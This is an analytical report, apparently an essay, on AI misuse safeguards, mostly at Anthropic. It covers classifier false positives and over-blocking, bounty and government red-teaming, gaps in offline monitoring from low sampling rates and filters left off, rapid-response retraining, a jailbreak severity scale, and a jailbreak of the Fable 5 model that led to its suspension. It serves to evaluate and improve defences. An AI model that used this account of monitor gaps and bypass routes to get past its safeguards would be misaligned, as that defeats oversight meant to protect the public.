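| Cheap classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and plausible, since the probe reuses work the model has already done. The fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reported an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 came from the small 2025 sample with the chemical-weapons classifiers. Compared with the 0.073 per cent in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system also wrongly blocks a few more requests than the two intermediate designs did, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for a filter that uses an eighth as much computing as the more efficient of the two.

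The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the amount of testing suggests. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours testing the final system and found one serious jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half the questions between the two tests.

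No participant got all eight answers out of the final system, which is encouraging. No participant did so with the design that used the low-compute and large classifiers either, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI also runs requests through a fast filter that uses little compute before examining them more thoroughly. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's first filter checks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

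### The people behind the average

Even when wrong blocks average 0.05 per cent of requests, a few people can face a much higher rate. If biology made up 1 per cent of traffic and accounted for all the wrong blocks, one biology question in 20 would be blocked. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that its classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

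Wrongly blocked requests mostly affected biologists when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model and blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. After the launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. Users should now have far less trouble asking about lab results, symptoms and coursework.

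Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company does not count these blocks as false positives, because the classifier is meant to block work that could be used for either medicine or weapons. The classifier could therefore block every request from a vaccine researcher without raising a false-positive rate defined this way.

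*False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, relays reports from developers that Fable 5 also blocked routine work on low-level code in C, C++ and Rust, particularly when files contained words such as "hook" or "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust. Labs can use complaints like these to find out which groups of users a filter blocks, but not how often it blocks them.

Users may not have typed the words that cause a block. On the related models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For example, a programmer who opens someone else's security library could trigger the filter with an innocent question.

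The published rates for Fable 5 are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology site, relayed an early figure from Anthropic that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The December rate of 0.05 per cent was a share of requests, not sessions. If a session contains 20 requests and blocks fall at random, 5 per cent of sessions corresponds to about 0.25 per cent of requests, which is five times the December rate.

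Complaints also depend on users knowing that a safeguard has intervened. At launch, Fable 5 restricted some work on developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later apologised and made the restriction visible. While the safeguard was hidden, harmless users could not have known to report a mistake, so a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that it rarely blocked harmless work.

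### Exemptions, weaker models and trusted access

Developers can also lower the burden without improving the filter, by exempting some users from it or by making a block less disruptive.

Before Anthropic exempts a customer from its classifiers, reviewers check whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that one large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also offers a government version without the classifiers to anyone who has access to classified networks and the right US security clearance, which millions of people hold.

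An attacker can abuse an exemption by getting approved or by stealing an approved user's login. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting entire large organisations and began exempting individual employees who could show they needed it. This leaves fewer logins worth stealing, but 10,000 is still a lot to protect. Anthropic also began to consider whether an organisation's own work could increase the risk of harm.

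Anthropic also created a larger exemption by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 workers on its human feedback platforms used its models without the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had reviewed the deliberate exemptions itself, but outside vendors vetted these workers, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

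For everyone else, Anthropic now often passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. It first sent requests blocked on Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it was sending blocked biology questions to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and usually gets an answer. In the API, Anthropic identifies the classifier that fired, which helps customers work out what went wrong.

This makes each false positive less disruptive to the user, but doesn't eliminate the disruption. In Anthropic's apps for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger the filter again. One wrong block can therefore affect an afternoon's work but count as a single request in the statistics. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including those its biology classifier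 stops, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. Cybersecurity is not one of them, which suggests that programmers still face more wrong blocks in that category.

A fallback is only as safe as the weaker model it uses. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's ability to carry out long biological research tasks, and Opus 5 has its own safeguards. But each time developers replace the weaker model with a better one, they have to check again that the fallback does not give an attacker what the filter was blocking. The notice also helps attackers, who learn at once that an attempt has failed and can change the wording.

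Trusted-access programmes go further and offer vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. This lets Anthropic keep a strict filter for the public while still giving vetted vaccine laboratories access to the model. It also makes vetting more important, since someone who gets through it by deception faces looser safeguards on the most capable model.

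OpenAI's framework lets the company rely on vetting too. Such programmes probably favour established organisations, which can document their work more easily than independent researchers can.

### Harmful requests that nobody noticed

Labs cannot tell from refusal rates how many harmful requests got through. In the invented example, the filter caught nine of the ten harmful requests and produced 5,009 blocks in all. A filter that caught only one would produce 5,001. The total would vary by about 70 between batches of 10 million exchanges through chance alone, so a difference of eight would not be noticeable.

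Anthropic's human feedback platforms are an extreme case, with no blocks recorded for eleven months. Perfect classifiers would have produced the same record if every user had been harmless. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a post on a little-known site. Staff then checked 62 conversations that the model had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff could read only a tiny part of the 133 million exchanges, and the scan, like a live classifier, could have missed a well-disguised request.

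A similar doubt applies to a September 2026 misuse report, in which Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The report covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but the public could use Fable for only about two months of that time. Attackers may have stayed with weaker models because the safeguards put them off, or some may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

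## Finding the failures that the safeguards miss

A developer can only find out what gets past its filter by looking for it or persuading others to look. Anthropic pays outside hackers, attacks its own systems, gives government testers access, searches stored conversations, hires firms to watch criminal forums and takes reports from the public.

| Channel | Who looks | What counts as a finding | When it arrives | What it tends to miss |
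|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Approved outside hackers | A jailbreak that gets detailed answers to set questions | At any time, and before major changes to the classifiers | Gaps outside the set questions, and jailbreaks that sell for more elsewhere |
| Internal red-teaming | Employees | Any weakness in the safeguards | Before launch and after | Attacks that the safeguards' own designers would not think of |
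| Government testing | Specialists at public institutes | Weaknesses, including ones that take deep knowledge to find | After sustained work, before launch and after | Faults in systems the testers cannot reach |
| Offline monitoring | AI models, then staff | A suspicious conversation, or a pattern across many | After the user has the answer | Conversations that the company does not store or sample |
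| Threat intelligence | Hired firms | A jailbreak or stolen login on offer | Once somebody posts or sells it | Anything that stays in a closed group |
| Public reports | Users and bystanders | Whatever strikes them as wrong | Unpredictably | Misuse by people who want to continue it |

### Paying outsiders to attack

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. By the time ASL-3 began, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that produced better answers and worked on more questions. Anthropic reasoned that the top reward would come to $520 an hour if a skilled attacker needed about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak.

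That hourly rate assumes the hacker succeeds. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams shared $55,000 in the public contest of February 2025. All the participants together put in about 3,700 hours, so the prize money comes to about $15 an hour. A hacker who gives himself one chance in ten of earning the top reward in 50 hours can expect $52 an hour, plus whatever he gets for partial results. The hourly rate stops mattering once he finds something, because he has already worked the hours. He will then compare the reward with what a criminal would pay.

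The top reward has since risen and apparently fallen again. It was $45,000 in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and $35,000 in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a page of terms dated 16 March. Neither document explains the difference. At 50 hours per jailbreak, $35,000 would be $700 an hour, but the newer classifiers probably take longer to break.

Hackers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to Anthropic's most advanced public model with its live classifiers. They try to extract answers to a set of harmful biology questions (eight as of February 2026), and an automatic grader rates how informative the answers are. Partial successes earn smaller sums, which keeps people taking part and reporting weaknesses they might otherwise not mention. Since May 2025 the programme has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month. Before a significant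 change to the classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty on the new version.

The fixed questions make results comparable, but they don't test for gaps elsewhere in biology. Anthropic also trains its classifiers on what the hackers try, so the classifiers may become better at blocking attacks on these questions than attacks across the subject as a whole. The agreement forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has repaired it. This keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also lets Anthropic decide whether to reveal how many jailbreaks the programme has found.

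Most of the published results come from Anthropic's research on new classifiers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, counts it as progress that the latest defences withstood 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. That result still leaves room for a fair number of undiscovered flaws. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* hours, its rate could still be up to 3 ÷ *n* per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,700 hours, that upper limit is about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. If 100 hackers each spent 11 hours a month, the average in the 2025 contest, they would reach 570 hours in about two weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,700 hours of testing is too little to show that.

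### Red-teamers in the company and in government

A lab's employees know how its classifiers work and can attack them before anyone else has access. Anthropic set a goal of reaching "world-class internal red-teaming" by 1 January 2027, which it defines as outdoing all the bounty participants combined.

The goal depends on how hard the bounty participants try. If rewards fall or the hackers lose interest, the internal team can overtake them without improving. The team could also be compared with a stronger group, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels.

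AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test AI systems by agreement with the developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them prototypes of its classifiers before launch, along with versions of the model that ranged from completely unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it as Anthropic added each layer of protection. They also saw internal documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for their attempts. At critical times the two sides were in touch daily.

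The institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped related ones. The testers also built software that automatically improves weak attacks, and they questioned Anthropic's evidence and its plans for monitoring and response. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said his team had worked with most of the leading developers over two years, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and had found attacks and helped fix the weaknesses they exposed.

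Such access helps explain the institutes' success. A criminal cannot read the classifiers' scores, so an ordinary attacker might not find a jailbreak that AISI found. But Zvi cautions against treating AISI as the upper limit of what attackers can do, and a hostile state could presumably put more people on the task.

### Searching stored conversations

Offline monitoring can outperform live filters because no user is waiting for it, and it can also compare requests made weeks apart. Anthropic (2026) still has an October 2024 plan on its policy page in which a simple, low-cost model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. Jailbreaks found this way would be used to train the live classifiers.

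To find out how well its monitor works, a developer needs conversations it already knows are attacks, and the bounty supplies them. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would run its monitors on bounty traffic for this purpose.

catch rate = successful jailbreaks the monitor flags ÷ all successful jailbreaks in the bounty

Suppose bounty hackers submit 40 successful jailbreaks and the monitor flags 34 of them, a catch rate of 85 per cent. If the same monitor then finds 17 jailbreaks in customer traffic, the developer can estimate that there were about 20 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because bounty hackers have permission to attack and no reason to hide, whereas a criminal will try to look like an ordinary customer. Bounty traffic is also of little use for measuring false alarms, since nearly everyone in it is attacking.

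Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives no catch rate. It says the company had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological misuse because it had not found it actionable enough to prioritise. That is believable, since almost everything a monitor flags in ordinary traffic will be harmless and somebody has to check it. But monitoring was also supposed to show which jailbreaks people use in practice, and without it Anthropic depends more on attackers being caught elsewhere. The change also shows in how Anthropic checks whether its classifiers cover all the dangerous subjects. In 2025 it planned to consult experts and study patterns of use, but by February 2026 it was relying on experts and internal evaluations.

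Offline monitoring has since reappeared in Anthropic's publications. A 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards lists it among the layers in use, and in August *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended it to most use of advanced AI agents by its own staff. The monitoring of agents looks mainly for misbehaving models, so it does not show that the search for biological misuse by customers has resumed at full strength.

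The internal monitors also show how much depends on sampling. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog, the monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 25 per cent, 0.2 per cent or even 0.02 per cent of others. If a monitor samples each request independently, the chance that it reads at least one from a series is:

chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − share sampled)^(number of requests)

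At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance of sampling at least one of 50 requests is about one in ten. At 25 per cent, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The cyber incidents that Anthropic's models caused during testing all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. Monitors also have flaws. A tester from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the August report.

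### How long to keep the data

Nobody can search deleted conversations, and some business customers use Anthropic's models on the condition that the company stores nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. According to rud.is, by August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

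The argument for examining many requests together is that a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist entirely of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic described attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account or login key against the customer's own systems or staff. It caught several of these only by looking across many requests over time.

Thirty days is still short compared with the weapons projects Anthropic fears. At most thirty days of a sixty-day project would be in storage at once, so a monitor would have to recognise it from half the evidence or keep a record of earlier warnings. Longer storage would help, but it would also leave more medical, legal and commercial secrets where a thief or careless employee could reach them. rud.is expects trouble with customers in heavily regulated industries, some of whom may leave.

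### A spying campaign found through monitoring

The best-known misuse that Anthropic has found in its own traffic is a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. In November 2025 the company reported that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and, after investigating for about ten days, had traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then widened its detection, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on spotting such campaigns earlier.

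The case shows that monitoring can uncover a capable attacker whom the live safeguards did not stop. It does not show how many other attackers went unnoticed, and it did not test the ASL-3 classifiers, which targeted biological weapons. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic.

Later cases have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. But it chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it said they "aren't typical misuse", as the radio station WDBO reported, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is. The number of banned accounts is not a reliable measure either, because Anthropic can ban accounts for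 reasons as ordinary as use from a country it does not serve. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Criminal forums and public tips

Anthropic pays firms to search public forums and the dark web for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and login keys stolen from customers who are exempt from the classifiers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that these firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces since May 2025. It added that it could not easily tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the places where people trade them.

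Members of the public can report claimed jailbreaks they come across by chance, even if they don't understand how the safeguards work. Anthropic (2025) began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public sites, and Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) provides a form for these reports.

Tips can also expose failures unrelated to jailbreaks. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors at its data-labelling suppliers who had exploited a flaw to get a login key. They had used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but The Next Web reports that it had been open for several weeks, so a faster response would hardly have reduced the exposure.

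A bounty is also badly suited to finding a filter that has been left switched off, because bounty hackers attack a model whose filters are running. Biological classifiers were left off for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors worked. Zvi concludes from this that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them rather than used a jailbreak.

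A developer can look for such faults by sending every product requests that it should block. Anthropic already did this on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, using identical test prompts to check that all of them blocked the same material. But in its February report, it had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations and flagged 1,197 as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The company concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

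### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams that search for failures separately can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose bounty participants find 12 flaws in a filter, an internal team finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The internal team found 4 of the participants' 12 flaws, or one third. If its 10 flaws are also one third of all the flaws in the filter, the total is 30.

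estimated total = (flaws found by the first team × flaws found by the second) ÷ flaws found by both = (12 × 10) ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves 12 that nobody has seen.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that each flaw is equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Red-teamers read the same research, try the same known methods and find the easy flaws first, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate.

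Suppose the filter really has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard. The bounty finds half of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones, or 10 + 2 = 12. The internal team finds 40 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones, or 8 + 2 = 10. On average, about 4 flaws will appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The developer sees the same counts as before, 12, 10 and 4, and again estimates 30 flaws, with 12 unseen. In fact 42 are unseen, and most are hard ones that a patient attacker might find.

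If Anthropic repairs a flaw from the bounty before the internal team starts, that team cannot find it again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Both teams therefore need to test the same unrepaired version. They also need to agree on what counts as one flaw, since Anthropic says that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. Because the numbers are small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate considerably. It would be 40 with 3 shared flaws and 24 with 5.

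Even so, a developer could learn a lot from it, especially by comparing teams that work differently, such as bounty participants and a government institute. Anthropic has the lists it would need, but its February 2026 report gives neither the number of jailbreaks from each channel nor the overlap between channels.

### Can anyone check the 2025 forecast?

In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. When it revisited the forecast in its February 2026 Risk Report, it said it knew of no such jailbreak in at least the previous six months, which would put the result within the forecast.

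The claim is fairly credible, because the forecast covers only jailbreaks that a simple internet search would find, and a company that pays people to look for them would probably have noticed one. Still, readers have to take Anthropic's word for it, because to check the forecast they would need to know when each jailbreak became public, when Anthropic closed it and how much it degraded the model's answers.

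The report contains no such list. It says that Anthropic had repaired all the jailbreaks from its bounty and outside red-teamers except the most recent. The repairs had taken longer than Anthropic had hoped, but the report doesn't give their length. If each repair took 30 days, two public jailbreaks in a year would add up to 60 days, more than the 37 days at the low end of the forecast.

Anthropic promised to revisit repair times in its next Risk Report, which appeared in August 2026. Zvi found that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. Neither he nor rud.is nor The Next Web mentions repair times or a count of days with a working jailbreak. On this evidence, readers cannot check Anthropic's published verdict on its own forecast.

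The contractors' platforms complicate even that verdict, because the classifiers there were off for about 50,000 people every day between the launch of ASL-3 and the February report. Anthropic treats an outage that lets harmful answers through as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. The forecast may still have held for the public, whose requests passed through the classifiers. But in February 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

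## Ranking and repairing a discovered jailbreak

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgent the problem is and fix it. Blocking the exact wording reported achieves little, because an attacker can rephrase it in minutes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to block a whole family of attacks after seeing a single example. Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, made this method part of its ASL-3 safeguards.

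### Retraining a classifier on variants of an attack

In rapid response, a language model reads the reported jailbreak, summarises how it works and writes new attacks that use the same method to ask for other harmful things. The developer then retrains its classifier on these attacks and on ordinary harmless requests. Because the attacks cover different topics, the classifier learns to recognise the method they share.

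Peng and colleagues tried this on three language models with six published kinds of attack. Given one example of each kind, the best classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. One kind of attack hid the request in a simple cipher, and its unseen variant used Morse code. The lower figure is the better guide to real use, because attackers change their methods once a repair stops them.

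Much of the benefit came from the number of variants. A classifier retrained without variants still let through 12 per cent of attacks on average, while one retrained on 1,000 variants of each kind let through about 1.3 per cent. The team also tried a simpler repair, in which a model wrote text patterns that match known attacks. The patterns worked well against those attacks but much less well against altered ones.

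Rapid response only works if the developer finds out about the jailbreak. The team warned against relying on it alone where a single harmful answer can cause great damage, since the repair comes after that answer. A repair within days could still interrupt a novice's weeks-long biological weapons project. Rapid response is less suited to hacking, because one working attack on an important program may be enough to cause great damage.

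### Anthropic's test in May 2025

Before it launched ASL-3, Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from its past red-teaming. It split the prompts by date, retrained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent.

Splitting the prompts by date makes this a fairly demanding test, because the classifier had to stop later attacks. But as in Anthropic's other automated tests, nobody had adapted their attacks to the new classifier, so the result probably overstates how well a repair holds up.

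Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Putting it into service could add days.

time a jailbreak stays open = time to notice it + time to retrain and evaluate + time to deploy

Suppose a jailbreak circulates for a week before anyone at the company notices, and deploying the repair takes three days. Retraining and evaluation add less than three hours to those ten days, so doing them twice as fast would barely shorten the exposure. To shorten it substantially, the developer has to notice jailbreaks sooner or deploy repairs faster.

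The repair also made the classifier block more harmless requests. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, probably because the classifier had become more likely to flag biology in general. Anthropic expected to correct this by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. Without such corrections, repeated repairs could keep raising the rate. Five increases of this size would take it from 17.9 to about 36 per cent.

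### When retraining is not enough

Anthropic's estimate of one to ten days for a repair covers only adjustments to its classifiers. It expected some attacks to expose weaknesses that retraining would not fix. It planned to address these with new defences or a new architecture, which would take weeks to months. It later made a redesign of this kind when it switched to a classifier that reads the request and answer together.

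Anthropic said its choice of repair would depend on whether the jailbreak was public, how good and how general its answers were, what the repair would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. These factors can conflict. Temporarily blocking a whole subject may be the fastest response to a public jailbreak, but it also harms the most legitimate users. In 2025 Anthropic had no published method for weighing these factors against each other.

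### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is working on the scale with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

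Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert | Available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | The technique works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The jailbreak works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
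| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

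Graders can raise the resulting level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already produced an especially dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair will be available soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. The rule stops a developer from calculating a high score and then justifying a lower one, but a developer can still score the capability gain too low, and a zero for capability gain determines the calculated level by itself.

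Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the jailbreak would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

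This is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only does what a free tool already does. But AI developers help set the baseline. Each time one of them releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, later jailbreaks that unlock the same ability are rated lower. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of danger even if no jailbreak along the way was rated above CJS-0. Google DeepMind's reasoning about marginal risk has the same weakness.

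The rating is meant to guide how fast the developer responds. Anthropic promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as staff confirm the severity. The company is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

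### The safety margin

To judge a jailbreak, graders also need to know what the classifier was supposed to block. This is hard to define in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Both look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that someone could use to break in. Security professionals also write exploits, programs that use such a flaw, to show a client that the danger is real. Anthropic sorted requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

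| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
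| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic would like to allow but blocks as a precaution. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks, and a request for ransomware scores 80. An attacker disguises it, which lowers the score to 50. A cut-off of 70 would let the disguised request through. Lowering the cut-off to 40 blocks it, but also blocks a student's harmless question that scores 45. The margin is the range between 40 and 70, and the attacker now needs a disguise that brings the score below 40.

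The margin also means that some jailbreaks get past the classifier without producing anything harmful. If someone rewords the student's question until it scores 35, the classifier has technically failed, but the person only gets an answer Anthropic would have been happy to give. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, which makes it less serious than a universal one.

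A strict filter can therefore look weak. Widening the margin blocks more harmless requests, and a red-teamer can claim a jailbreak for unlocking any of them. The number of reported jailbreaks could rise while the system becomes safer. But it is also convenient for a developer to say that a jailbreak unlocked only requests in the margin, and outsiders can test that claim only if they know where the margin ends.

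### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its widest safety margin so far. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on the safeguards.

Before Fable 5's release, an outside partner sent it single harmful requests on subjects such as planning cyberattacks, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none, according to The Hacker News (2026). In Anthropic's own pre-release test, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, but Anthropic did not try to get around the classifiers in that test.

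Users mostly complained that the filters were too strict. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post loosely related to security, and security veteran Matt Suiche said a request to write secure code set off the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

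On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past those filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. The researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

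Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration demanded that Anthropic repair the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Decoder places the 90-minute deadline later, with the formal order at 5:20 p.m. The accounts agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models voluntarily and that users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

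The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

### The dispute over how serious it was

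Government officials believed that Amazon had unlocked parts of Mythos's abilities that threatened national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by repairing the jailbreak or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic replied that the technique was simple, that other models could do the same and that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

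Anthropic later tested this and reported that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

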